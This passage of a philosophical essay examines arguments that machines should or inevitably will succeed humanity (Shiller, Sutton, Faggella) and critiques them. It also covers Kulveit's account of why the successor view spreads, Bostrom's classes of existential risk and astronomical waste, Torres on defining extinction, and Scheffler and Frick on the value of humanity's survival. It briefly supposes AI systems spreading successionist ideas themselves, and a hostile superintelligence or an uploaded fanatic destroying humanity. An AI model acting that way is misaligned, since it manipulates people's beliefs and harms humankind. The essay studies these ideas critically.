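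4. Therefore it would be wrong to prefer that humans, and not machines, inherit the future.

Many people who do not want humanity replaced could accept the argument as far as step 3. If a machine can suffer, the fact that it runs on silicon seems a poor reason to ignore its suffering. Others reject the second premise because they think people may favour humankind much as they favour their own families. But the argument fails even if every premise is true, because step 4 does not follow from step 3.

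Equal consideration does not require anyone to be replaced. A person who believes that the French and the Japanese matter equally would conclude that both should be left in peace, not that one may replace the other. In the same way, a machine that mattered as much as a person would have a claim not to be enslaved or destroyed, and people would have the same claim against the machine. The comparison with race is also misleading for machines that do not yet exist, because racism wrongs people who already exist, while declining to build a conscious machine treats no machine unfairly.

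Successionists sometimes combine the appeal to equality with a claim of superiority. Faggella, in a phrase that Kulveit quotes, looks forward to a being "above man as man is above rodents". Someone could consistently hold that equal interests deserve equal weight and that a superior mind would have greater interests than ours, but then the reason for succession is those greater interests rather than impartiality.

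### Shiller's argument from better lives

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), develops the argument from greater value more carefully than anyone else discussed here. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match human ones in every respect that matters morally, but without ageing, cruelty and our other defects.
2. These beings could live much better lives than humans do and use resources more efficiently.
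3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Humankind could end at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
5. Therefore, once such beings are possible, people should arrange for humankind to end so that its resources can support them.

Shiller rules out forcing extinction on people against their wishes. He imagines each generation being smaller than the last, with the final humans enjoying the company of their artificial progeny. He leaves open whether replacement would be a duty, but calls it "the good and decent thing for us to do". Unlike de Garis's cosmists, he bases his argument for succession on how well lives go and does not treat intelligence as valuable in itself.

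The third premise, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle, is the main moral claim in his argument. He defends it by starting from the less controversial idea that it is wrong to benefit ourselves slightly at great cost to future generations. His example is climate change. A policy that warms the planet also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so in the long run different people will exist. Those who live on the hotter planet cannot complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Most of us still think the policy is wrong. Shiller infers that it is wrong because it chooses a future with less well-being over one with more, regardless of who lives in each, and that this gives us the same kind of reason to choose an even better future.

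Shiller adds that nearly every large policy will have some bad effects in the far future. If only harms counted, almost all of them would be wrong, so he concludes that benefits must count too. This argument supports less than he needs, because benefits to future people might justify a policy that also does some harm without giving anyone a reason to make sacrifices to produce those benefits. A surgeon may cause pain to cure a patient who has agreed to the operation, but it does not follow that people must seek out operations. Shiller's first argument is stronger, at least for someone who takes an impersonal view. Someone with a person-affecting view would reject the principle, and could explain what is wrong with global warming by the harm it does to people already alive.

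Shiller also considers three objections that accept his assumptions about technology. One is that imperfections give human lives depth. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections improve a life, and that evolution is unlikely to have given humans the ideal set. This is a good answer, since few people think a slightly higher risk of cancer would benefit their children.

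Another objection is that humans could improve themselves instead, as transhumanists hope. Shiller thinks it would probably be easier to build good minds from scratch than to repair ours. That may be true for present-day engineers, but a civilization that could design an ideal mind would presumably also be much better at repairing human ones, perhaps with help from the minds it had designed. Shiller's stronger argument is that human bodies need a lot of food and space, so even perfected humans would use resources that could support more artificial beings.

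The last objection is that humankind adds to the diversity of the world. Shiller replies that artificial beings could be far more varied than people are, and that his proposal is consistent with keeping a small number of humans in "small communities". This concession weakens his case for extinction more than he suggests. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and a generation of 8 billion people would shrink to about 8 million after ten generations, or roughly three centuries. By then 99.9 per cent of the resources that humans now use could go to the machines, and extinction would add only the remaining 0.1 per cent. Shiller's reasoning therefore supports a much smaller human population but gives almost no reason to end the species.

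Keeping some humans would also be a precaution against error. Shiller grants that it would be "very reasonable" to doubt whether we could ever know that an artificial mind had been created, but observes that this leaves the moral question untouched. A simple calculation shows how much the doubt matters. Suppose a future with only humans would be worth H, and a future with only machines would be worth S if the machines are conscious and nothing if they are not. If p is the probability that they are conscious, replacement has the higher expected value when

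p × S > H.

If S is ten times H, p only has to be above 10 per cent, so doubt about machine consciousness does not defeat Shiller's argument by itself. But the formula compares replacing humankind with never doing so, and people would have other choices. They could wait a century for better evidence, which is a short time in a future that might last millions of years. They could also give most resources to the machines but keep a human population that could recover if the machines turned out to feel nothing. Both choices would keep most of the possible gain with less risk of losing everything.

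Shiller allows that his argument may be a *reductio*, showing that one of its assumptions must be false because together they lead to an absurd conclusion. He suggests that sceptics could deny that artificial minds are possible or knowable, that our value is replaceable, or that we owe much to future generations. A less drastic response is to accept all his assumptions and conclude that conscious machines should exist in great numbers alongside humans.

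### If succession is inevitable

Sutton gave Patel an argument that succession will happen whether or not anyone wants it:

1. No government or organization controls the world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.
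5. Therefore succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable.

Patel accepted all four premises, but they are not equally secure. Governments have phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer despite their many disagreements, so restraint is possible without a world government. The fourth premise is true of humans and chimpanzees, but much less so within human societies, where the cleverest people rarely run the country. A world governed by enhanced humans would also satisfy the conclusion, so even a sound version of the argument would not show that machines will replace humankind.

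To conclude that succession would be good, the argument needs a further premise, such as that whatever is inevitable is good. That premise is false. The Sun will inevitably make the Earth uninhabitable one day, but this does not make it good. The same gap undermines Verdon's appeal to thermodynamics, because the universe could tend towards something good or something terrible.

If succession is inevitable, that might still affect what people ought to do, because nobody would be at fault for failing to prevent it. But inevitability would not make it permissible to bring succession about sooner or in a worse form, just as the fact that everyone will die does not make murder permissible. It also would not give anyone a reason to help, since something truly inevitable will happen without them. Sutton advised people to meet AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" in a speech that BetaKit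 covered in *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*. Courage may be a sensible response to something unavoidable, but pride is appropriate only if there is something good to be proud of.

Sutton also admits that outcomes could be good or bad, which leaves the most important choices open. Even if machines were certain to inherit the world, people could still influence which machines inherited it and what happened to those already living there.

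### Why the successor view spreads

Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, asks why people might come to believe the successor view, whether or not it is true. He suggests that it relieves distress. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they keep building it and want to think of themselves as good. Others grieve at the thought that machines will make human achievements obsolete, or find the danger of extinction too terrible to think about. People also like to be on the winning side of history, and they have learned from a few centuries of experience that technological progress usually makes life better. All this conflicts with the thought that AI might end humankind.

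Successionism removes the conflict by casting AI builders as heroes and human extinction as the next step in evolution. Kulveit thinks such an ideology can arise without anyone designing it. People constantly recombine ideas already in circulation, such as guilt about humanity's treatment of animals or the belief that progress is unstoppable, and the combinations that bring relief tend to spread. He expects the pressure to be strongest among people closest to the development of advanced AI. He adds that AI systems may spread milder versions of the idea themselves, for instance by talking about partnership between humans and machines.

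Kulveit's explanation is plausible, but he supports it with examples rather than a survey or experiment. Distress about AI risk cannot fully explain the view, because Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when few people were worried about that risk. This does not refute Kulveit, who is trying to explain why old ideas spread. Researchers could test his prediction about who will be most attracted to the view, for example by comparing what people at AI companies and people in other technical jobs think of human extinction. Musk's change from hoping that people were not a bootloader to calling it a success also fits the pattern, though a few short posts are weak evidence of anyone's motives.

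One reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that it is bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write a similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat overlapping concerns about the spread of beliefs in AI doom. He had already said that he considers successionism false and dangerous, and had listed some counter-arguments in an appendix, but the memetic explanation does not depend on them.

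The origin of a belief does not show that it is false. A student might believe a theorem only because it comforts her, and the theorem could still have a proof. But an explanation like Kulveit's can reduce the weight we give to the number of believers. If people in AI companies would find successionism attractive whether or not it was true, its popularity among them is little evidence in its favour.

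The same reasoning applies to those who reject the view. Shiller calls hesitation understandable "from creatures attached to their own existence", and compares this attachment to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. Natural selection would have made us dislike the idea of being replaced even if the replacement were an improvement. Each side can therefore explain why the other would hold its view whether or not it were true, but neither explanation shows whether machines would live better lives than ours, or whether that would be a reason to let humankind end.

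## Posthuman life as an extension of human values, and existential risk as its loss

Nick Bostrom wants people to become posthuman but does not want machines or anyone else to replace them. He argues that people who care about human beings already have reason to hope for posthuman lives, because those lives may contain things we would value if we understood them. He treats greater intelligence as one part of such a life, alongside health and emotional depth. If posthuman lives would be as good as he thinks, humanity could lose most of the value of its future without anyone dying early, and he counts that loss as an existential catastrophe.

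### Values we may already have

Bostrom argues in *Transhumanist Values* that human beings can reach only a small part of the range of possible experience. Chimpanzees lack the brainpower to understand human philosophy or the subtleties of human relationships, and people may be in the same position relative to posthumans. Short lives also limit people. Bostrom wonders what Beethoven or Goethe would be like if they were still alive and healthy. He admits that they might have become "rigid old grumps" who talked only about their youth, but they might also have reached a maturity nobody can now imagine.

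Bostrom uses a theory that David Lewis published in 1989 to explain why we should care about posthuman goods that are so far beyond us. Lewis held that you value something exactly when you would want to want it if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as you could. Philosophers call such theories dispositional because they define a person's values by how she would respond under certain conditions, much as we call a glass fragile because it would break if it fell. Wanting something is not enough to make it one of your values, since a smoker who craves a cigarette may wish that he didn't, and in that case smoking is not one of his values.

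Suppose there could be a kind of music that only someone with a posthuman memory could follow. A woman alive today does not want to hear it, since she has no idea what it would be like. But if she would want to want it once she knew it fully and was thinking clearly, then on Lewis's theory it is already one of her values, and she could pursue it without giving up any of her present values. Bostrom concludes that transhumanists need not favour posthumans over humans. They can favour humans by "enabling us to realize our ideals better", even if some of those ideals are beyond our current biology.

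Lewis's theory explains how a good we cannot imagine could be one of our values, but it does not establish that any posthuman good is one. Bostrom claims only that some posthuman goods "may well be". The theory could also give results that transhumanists would dislike. Someone who knew what a posthuman life was like, and thought about it clearly, might still want to want an ordinary human one. She might also want to want humankind to continue, which would make its continuation one of her values on the same grounds.

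It is also unclear how anyone could become acquainted with posthuman music without first acquiring a posthuman brain. By then, surgeons would already have changed the person judging the music. Suppose another operation would make me love counting blades of grass, and make me glad that I loved it. It would be odd to conclude that I value counting grass now. The theory therefore needs a way to distinguish changes that reveal a good from changes that merely create a taste for it. Gradual additions to what a person can already do seem more like changes that reveal a good. Relatedly, Bostrom recommends a "careful, incremental exploration" of posthuman life because people may not know which parts of themselves they would give up until they understand the options better.

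Despite these difficulties, the argument separates Bostrom from those who would welcome machine successors. For a machine's way of life to be good, it would have to be something that we would want to want if we understood it. The argument doesn't imply that it is good because the machine is intelligent or likes it. Daniel Faggella's worthy successor, which would discover new kinds of value, might or might not meet this requirement.

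### Would it be good for us to become posthuman?

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people now alive. The second claim does not follow from the first. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than Joe Bloggs, but turning Bloggs into Haydn might end Bloggs's existence. Bostrom sets aside whether anyone could produce posthumans, what it would cost and how it would affect society, so trying to produce them might be a mistake even if both claims are true.

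Bostrom thinks most people already value the three capacities he discusses, and that his claims are therefore a modest extension of ordinary ethics. For long and healthy life, he appeals to the judgement of old people. One study asked 414 hospital patients aged between 80 and 98 how much time they would give up in exchange for excellent health. About 41 per cent would give up none, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. Younger people often have less ambitious wishes. In a survey he cites, only 27 per cent said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent said reaching that age would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise, and a life without smoking, alcohol or stress. He suspects that people answer the first question the way they think is respectable.

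Bostrom defends the capacity to live to 900, which a person could stop using whenever she liked. Most people with a chance of another healthy year take it, which is quite good evidence that this capacity is worth having, even though a 90-year-old who wants another year may not want another at 900.

His evidence about intelligence is weaker. He has noticed that gifted people are at least as eager as others to improve their gifts. He guesses that if people were in solitary confinement for life, with books, paints and musical instruments but no hope of money or fame, the most talented would work at least as hard as the rest to develop their talents. An extra hundred dollars means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but extra ability does not seem to lose its value in this way. He argues that it would be surprising if extra ability suddenly became worthless just above the highest level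 any human has reached. He admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and that people may become talented because they were keen in the first place. He is right that the present human maximum has no special status, but the benefits could still level off a little way above it.

Emotions are harder to rank, so he instead compares us to young children, who cannot understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. All of us may be in the same position about emotions that our brains cannot yet produce.

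Bostrom claims only that his conclusions are plausible until someone produces evidence against them. The people who now judge long life or great talent to be good are not perfectly rational, informed or acquainted with posthuman life, as a dispositional theory of value requires. They might change their minds if they were.

Bostrom also compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the mountain and sees plains, forests, lakes and the sea. The tribe could reasonably expect such a large region to contain valuable resources, and Bostrom thinks the same applies to the far larger range of posthuman lives. But a larger range of possible lives also contains more terrible ones, and some may be worse than any human life could be. The comparison therefore gives us a good reason to explore posthuman life, but a much weaker reason to adopt it.

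One might object that becoming posthuman could not be good for us, however good posthuman life is. It would not be good for a clover to become a rhododendron, because what is good for a clover depends on the kind of thing it is. Perhaps what is good for a human being depends in the same way on a human way of life. Bostrom answers that a plant "needs" water only in the sense that a clock needs winding, whereas a person has interests that depend partly on what she cares about, or would care about under certain conditions. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks human nature fixes what can be good for us, but it does not address people whose deepest commitments would keep them human. Bostrom mentions a Mr Bloggs who would never go against his wife's most important wishes, one of which is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman might be bad for Mr Bloggs but regards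 him as a special case, though how unusual he is depends on how many people feel as Mrs Bloggs does.

### Access for everyone, and safety first

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom gives three conditions for achieving what transhumanists hope for: global security, technological progress and wide access. Wide access means that, ideally, everybody should have the opportunity to become posthuman, and it would not be enough for only a small elite to have it. His reasons include fairness, solidarity and practical considerations, such as improving one's own chances of being included.

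As part of this argument, he rejects the idea of killing six billion people and replacing them with similar ones. If equally good newcomers do not make up for the people they replace, he reasons, then a new population of posthumans would not make up for leaving the existing one behind. The analogy is imperfect, because people who miss an opportunity usually lose much less than people who are killed, but in both cases benefits to new people do not cancel what existing people lose or miss.

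In the same paper, Bostrom also writes that we may prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile, and that this reason does not depend on our being able to become posthuman ourselves. This brings him closer to Derek Shiller, who would let humankind dwindle peacefully so that artificial beings could live better lives. The replacement case does not count against Shiller's plan, because nobody would die involuntarily to make room for the artificial beings. But the wide-access condition conflicts with part of the plan, since it would entitle the last humans to a chance of becoming posthuman themselves, and not just to live alongside their successors.

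Bostrom's commitment to wide access also gives him a reason to hurry. About 150,000 people die every day without the chance to become posthuman, so other things being equal he wants the technology as quickly as possible. But he calls global security the project's "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" and says that people must avoid an existential catastrophe "at any cost", since nobody could explore posthuman life if everyone were dead.

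Bostrom cannot mean "at any cost" literally. That would seem to imply that people should never build anything that might be very dangerous, but by his definition, never developing the technology would also be an existential catastrophe.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In 2002, Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes and took some of their names from T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

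A bang is a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct. For example, a terrorist might release microscopic robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere. In 2002 Bostrom tentatively ranked this scenario first among the ways such life might end.

In a crunch, human life continues in some form but something permanently prevents it from developing into posthumanity. For example, a fundamentalist movement might take over the world and use advanced surveillance to make sure nobody ever challenges it.

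A shriek occurs when some form of posthumanity arrives but realizes only an extremely narrow part of what was possible and desirable. For example, the first person to upload her mind might make herself vastly more intelligent, stop anyone else from doing the same, and arrange the world to suit herself.

In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but gradually and irreversibly loses the things we value, or realizes only a tiny fraction of what it could have achieved. For instance, a hostile alien civilization might conquer it in a war that the distances involved made too slow to count as a bang. Bostrom was more worried that evolution might slowly erode what we value.

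He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but called this his subjective opinion. He considered crunches much less likely than bangs.

Three of these four definitions, all but that of a bang, mention posthumanity. Becoming posthuman is therefore part of what counts as avoiding catastrophe, rather than an additional good that might follow if humanity survives.

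### When a safe human world counts as a catastrophe

Under the 2002 definition, a world could suffer a crunch even if its people lived well and never noticed that anything was wrong. For example, a world government might abolish war and poverty but permanently prevent research that could make anyone posthuman. Ten billion people might then live to about 85 in good health, love their families and enjoy their work, and life would continue this way until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable.

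Bostrom argues that potential matters as well as present well-being. If the best posthuman lives would be far better than ours, a world that can never contain them has lost most of what it could have had. In his 2008 paper, he compares this loss to that of a child who never develops an adult's abilities, which we consider a misfortune even if the child is happy. He argues that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would think the same about someone who failed to.

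The comparison with a child who never grows up shows that a contented life can still involve a great loss. But we pity the child partly because she had a realistic prospect of becoming an adult. We don't pity a dog for lacking an adult human's intellect, since it could never have had one. Whether humanity would suffer a similar loss by never becoming posthuman depends on whether it could really have done so.

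This creates a problem for one of Bostrom's examples of a crunch, "technological arrest", in which becoming posthuman turns out to be so difficult that humanity never manages it. If becoming posthuman was impossible, it was never part of humanity's potential, and nothing was lost. The arrest can be a catastrophe only if people could have succeeded with more effort or better luck. Bostrom also writes that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risks would be "nil". He has already classified the failure to develop technology as an existential disaster, so this is true by definition and is not evidence that a simpler way of life would be dangerous.

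Transhumanists value individual choice, and Bostrom accepts that some people prefer to stay as they are. A free society that chose not to enhance anyone would not be a crunch as long as later generations could decide differently, because a crunch requires the permanent loss of the potential to become posthuman.

Even with this qualification, putting a happy world in the same category as an empty one can lead to strange advice. In 2002 Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Suppose one plan would certainly produce the peaceful but permanently human world described above, while another has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 10 per cent chance of leading to a flourishing posthuman civilization. Only the second plan has any chance of an okay outcome, so maxipok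 favours it, a choice that would horrify most people.

Bostrom is not committed to it, because he says maxipok is at best a rule of thumb and other moral aims matter too. But the example shows the problem with sorting futures into two categories. One can think that a permanently human world has lost a great deal and still think that extinction would be much worse.

Another criticism is that Bostrom's definition of existential risk leaves out disasters that belong in it. He calls the worst events of the past, including the world wars, "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, though tragic for the people immediately affected. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, objects that people who commit genocide try to permanently remove some ways of being human from the Earth. Such a loss seems to fit Bostrom's own idea of a lasting constraint on human potential.

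The objection is right that such losses are permanent. When a people is gone, everything its descendants would have made is lost too. Bostrom can reply that genocide is a local disaster on his scale, and that an existential one must drastically curtail the potential of all Earth-originating intelligent life. This reply is consistent, but it depends on comparing each atrocity with an entire possible posthuman future, which makes almost anything look small.

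### From posthumanity to technological maturity

Bostrom later made his classification less explicitly transhumanist. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) discusses four families of possible futures: extinction, recurrent collapse (civilization repeatedly falls and recovers), plateau (it stays at roughly one level) and posthumanity. He also proposes that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that possible technology could provide. If that is true, a permanent plateau requires something to stop the research. He avoids calling this growth in capability "progress" because more powerful technology does not necessarily make things better.

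*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines four new classes of existential risk in terms of technological maturity, which means having nearly as much economic productivity and control over nature as anyone could feasibly achieve. The new classes roughly match the old ones.

| 2002 class | Closest 2013 class | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | The end need not be sudden |
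| Crunch | Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Humanity falls short of maturity instead of posthumanity |
| Shriek | Flawed realization: humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a dismally and irreparably flawed way | The result need not be posthuman |
| Whimper | Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them permanently | The decline need not be gradual |

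The change in definitions matters for people who want advanced technology but do not want to alter human nature. Suppose a civilization can cure every disease and travel between the stars, but its members permanently choose to keep human minds and lifespans. Under the 2002 definitions, this might have counted as a crunch. Under the 2013 definitions, the civilization has not stagnated, because it is technologically mature. It would count as a flawed realization only if it produced much less value than it could have, and people who disagree about the value of posthuman life will disagree about whether it did.

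Bostrom therefore removed posthumanity from his definitions of existential risk and treated it as part of a judgement about what makes a future good. In practice, a technologically mature civilization may be hard to separate from a posthuman one. Such a civilization could probably prevent ageing, and under his 2008 definition anyone who stayed fully healthy for 200 years would be posthuman. To remain human, people would have to refuse attractive medical treatments.

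### Astronomical waste

So far, the loss of a posthuman future has been a loss of better lives. It might also be a loss of an enormous number of lives. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. He assumes that it has about 10¹³ stars, that future engineers could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from the resources around each one, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then support

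10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, then each century by which humanity delays colonizing the supercluster costs about 10³⁸ lives. Bostrom converts this to about 10²⁹ lives per second. (The exact quotient is nearer 3 × 10²⁸, but a factor of three hardly matters here.)

Because some people might doubt that simulated people would be conscious, Bostrom gives a second estimate that counts only biological humans, with ten billion around each star. The total is 10²³ people, and every second of delay still loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He mentions a much higher estimate by another writer but does not rely on it, because it assumes that people could put all the lost energy to productive use.

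These figures help explain why Bostrom would put a permanently human world on Earth in the same category as extinction. A population of ten billion on Earth for a billion years, with each person living a century, would total 10¹⁷ lives. By the biological estimate, the supercluster could hold a million times that number of people at once. If we simply count good lives, a happy Earth is far closer to an empty Earth than to a colonized supercluster.

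But the biological estimate does not require anyone to be posthuman, since ordinary people could settle other star systems if they had good enough spaceships. The argument therefore supports spreading into space much more directly than it supports changing human nature. The case for becoming posthuman still rests on how good posthuman lives would be.

The waste is a loss on an impersonal view but generally not on a person-affecting one, because no one is harmed by never existing. Bostrom argues that the choice of impersonal view matters little. The good might consist of pleasure alone, or it might include friendship, noble character and beauty. Either way, the waste is enormous as long as enough of the good adds up across people and we do not value people much less for living later.

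At first sight, this is an overwhelming reason to develop technology as fast as possible. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Speed affects when colonization happens, whereas safety affects whether it happens at all. Suppose that the colonized region would support good lives for T years, and that the probability of ever colonizing it is P. A safer plan raises that probability by one percentage point but delays colonization by D years. Without the safer plan, the expected number of good years is P × T. With it, the expected number is (P + 0.01) × (T − D). The safer plan is better when

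D < 0.01 × T ÷ (P + 0.01).

The safer plan raises the probability of survival from P to P + 0.01. Because P + 0.01 cannot be more than 1, this plan is always better if the delay is less than 1 per cent of T, the time available. Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years, one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of at least ten million years, or nearly twenty million if P is about a half. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to maximize total well-being should give priority to reducing existential risk.

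The number of lives per second cancels out of the formula because the supercluster would contain the same number of people per year whether humanity arrived early or late. The famous figure of 10²⁹ makes the future look important compared with other causes, but the argument for safety over speed would be just as strong if each star could support only one village.

Two other assumptions matter far more. One is that later lives count for as much as earlier ones. If we discounted the future slightly, the waste might still be enormous, but the case for putting safety before speed would be far weaker. If each year counted for 1 per cent less than the year before, and P was about a half, one percentage point of safety would justify a delay of only about two years. Many philosophers think that we should not discount well-being, because later pain hurts just as much.

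The other assumption is that the safer plan raises the chance of eventual success by one percentage point. Reducing the danger this century might not do this. Suppose civilization had a 20 per cent chance of being destroyed in every century, both before and after it spread into space. It could expect to last only about five centuries, and reducing this century's risk to 19 per cent would be worth a delay of five or six years. The reduction could be worth a delay of ten million years only if most of the danger lay in the near future. Settling many star systems would protect people against asteroids and ordinary wars, since no single disaster would reach everyone. It would help less against a hostile superintelligence that could follow them.

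The title *Astronomical Waste* refers to the loss caused by delay, although the paper's main conclusion is that this loss matters less than safety. According to the EA Forum's reference page *Astronomical waste*, later writers usually use the phrase for the loss from never colonizing space, or from colonizing it badly. Bostrom wants people to prevent this second kind of loss.

### The problem of good extinction

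All these arguments assume that we can tell an existential catastrophe from a good future. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2015) shows that this can be difficult. Many people use "existential risk" to mean a risk of human extinction. Torres imagines that, over millions of years, natural selection turns us into a new species, *Gedanken experimentus*, which is wiser, healthier and more altruistic than we are. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, even though nobody had killed us. If every human extinction is an existential catastrophe, this good outcome would count as one. Torres calls this the problem of good extinction.

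The problem is especially awkward for transhumanists, who hope to bring about something similar much faster. Torres goes further, claiming that transhumanism explicitly promotes the extinction of our species. This overstates Bostrom's view. Someone whose only posthuman capacity was a very long healthy life would still belong to our species, and people who preferred to remain as they are could do so. But if everyone eventually chose radical changes, there might be no *Homo sapiens* left, and Bostrom would not regard that as a disaster in itself.

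His definition of existential risk avoids the problem because it refers to Earth-originating intelligent life. *Gedanken experimentus* is intelligent and originated on Earth, so under this definition no catastrophe has occurred. But the definition faces what Torres calls the problem of bad extinction. Suppose the first person whose mind engineers upload is a religious extremist. The upload makes many copies of itself, and the copies create superintelligent beings that share its beliefs. These beings destroy humanity, then colonize space and live happily from then on. Intelligent life has survived and achieved everything technology could offer, so the definition seems to imply that no existential catastrophe has occurred.

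Bostrom could reply that potential means potential for something desirable, since his 2013 definition explicitly refers to "desirable future development". A civilization of fanatics might then be a catastrophe however well its technology worked. Most people would probably agree, but whether it was a catastrophe would then depend on how desirable the fanatics' lives were. If their lives were rich and happy enough, someone who judged futures purely by the well-being in them might have to conclude that the murder of every human being, though still the worst crime in history, was not an existential catastrophe.

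Another approach is to count our descendants as part of humanity. Bostrom did something like this in 2013, when he used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. *Gedanken experimentus* would then be a later form of humanity, so humanity would not have gone extinct. But the extremist's copies also descend from a human being, and much more directly than *Gedanken experimentus* does, so if origin is enough, the killers are humanity too. If descendants must also resemble us or share our values, somebody has to specify how closely. The broader use of the word can also mislead readers. Someone who reads that humanity will flourish for a billion years will probably picture people, although the sentence could be true even if no people existed.

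Torres tentatively suggests defining existential risk by its threat to "either our current population or any future population that we care about". This definition fits both examples. The slow change is not a catastrophe because we would be glad for *Gedanken experimentus* to come after us, but the fanatics' takeover is one because we do not want them to kill us.

But "we" care about different populations. Hans Moravec cared about intelligent machines and called them our children, while other people would see the same machines as invaders. On Torres's definition, a peaceful future with only machines might be an existential catastrophe for those people but not for Moravec. People in the growing field that *Democratising Risk* calls Existential Risk Studies may therefore agree that they are preventing existential catastrophes while trying to prevent different things.

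But Bostrom's definition has a similar difficulty, because people also disagree about what humanity's potential is. Torres points out that an anarcho-primitivist, who wants people to return to hunting and gathering, might think humanity would fulfil its potential by giving up the technology that transhumanists want to develop. Such a person could see Bostrom's posthuman civilization as an existential catastrophe.

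## The case for the continuation of humankind

People who welcome technology can still object to a future without human beings, even one full of intelligence and happiness. Many people think the survival of humankind matters for reasons beyond the number and quality of the lives it makes possible. The deaths involved in extinction cannot fully explain this. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The main difference from extinction is that others will outlive them. Four philosophers give quite different reasons to care about survival, and their accounts differ on whether those others must be human.

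### Scheffler and the people who come after us

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what we do now depends on there being people after us. He uses "afterlife" to mean the life of humanity after one's own death. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* connects this idea with John Stuart Mill's phrase "the onward rush of mankind".

Scheffler imagines two ways for humankind to end. In the first, you learn that you will live out your natural life, but an asteroid will destroy humanity thirty days after you die. In the second, people can no longer have children, so the species ends when everyone now alive has died of old age. He expects both stories to dismay us. Dismay at the asteroid might just be grief for the friends and children it would kill. The second story is better evidence that we care whether humankind continues, because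 infertility shortens nobody's life.

A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) gives Scheffler's explanation that people who value something want it to last. The bad news would also affect what they did in the meantime. A scientist working on a cancer cure that might take a century would have less reason to continue, and might come to doubt that her work was worthwhile. A course page from Pomona College quotes Scheffler's conclusion that the afterlife matters to us both "in its own right" and because many other things would stop mattering to us without it.

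Cooking dinner and comforting a friend would still be worthwhile without a next generation, and the scientist could fill her life with such activities. Her life might then be as good as before, though she could still reasonably mourn the end of humankind. Critics have also compared Scheffler's view to a Ponzi scheme. Humanity will die out one day whatever we do. If each generation's work is worthwhile only because of the next, the last generation's work is worthless, and so is the work of everyone before it. This would be a good objection if the value of our work depended entirely on later generations, but a cancer cure discovered in 2100 would save patients that year even if nobody were alive a million years later.

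Scheffler's argument is also more limited because it starts from how people react now. If our grandchildren grew up expecting machines to inherit the world, they might feel no dismay, and the argument would give them less reason to object.

### Frick and the value of humanity itself

*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we should maximize the number of happy lives, other things being equal. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is worth valuing for its own sake. This second reason does not depend on counting lives. Someone who values tigers in this way wants tigers to continue to exist, rather than wanting as many tigers as the Earth can hold.

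The two reasons can favour different futures. Suppose one future has ten billion people alive at a time for the next thousand years and then nobody, while another has a hundred million alive at a time for fifty thousand years. If everyone lives for a century, the first future contains a hundred billion lives and the second fifty billion. Someone who counts happy lives would choose the first, but someone who wants to sustain humanity has a reason to choose the second.

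Frick's answer also appeals to people who accept the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. A couple who decide against having a child, for example, do not seem to have made the world worse. If the intuition is correct, the happy lives that extinction would rule out give us no reason to prevent it, but the final value of humanity would still give us one.

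The philosopher John Broome objects that neutrality is "greedy". Suppose a policy makes everyone now alive poorer but also leads to the birth of some extra happy people. If their birth is neutral, the policy should be bad overall, because its only other effect is harmful. But on one natural way of making neutrality precise, we cannot rank populations of different sizes, so the policy is not worse than doing nothing. Broome calls this greedy because the supposedly neutral births stop the harm from making the outcome worse. This is a serious problem for neutrality, but humanity could have final value whether or not neutrality is true.

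Frick's view needs an account of what humanity is. The article *‘Humanity’* observes that few people use the word to mean simply all the humans now living, and that it seems to refer to something like a "corporate entity" independent of its members. The article also reports that Frick closes by asking what the survival of humanity would consist in, without giving a positive answer. Until someone gives one, we cannot use his argument to decide whether machines would continue humanity or end it.

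### Cohen's bias towards what already exists

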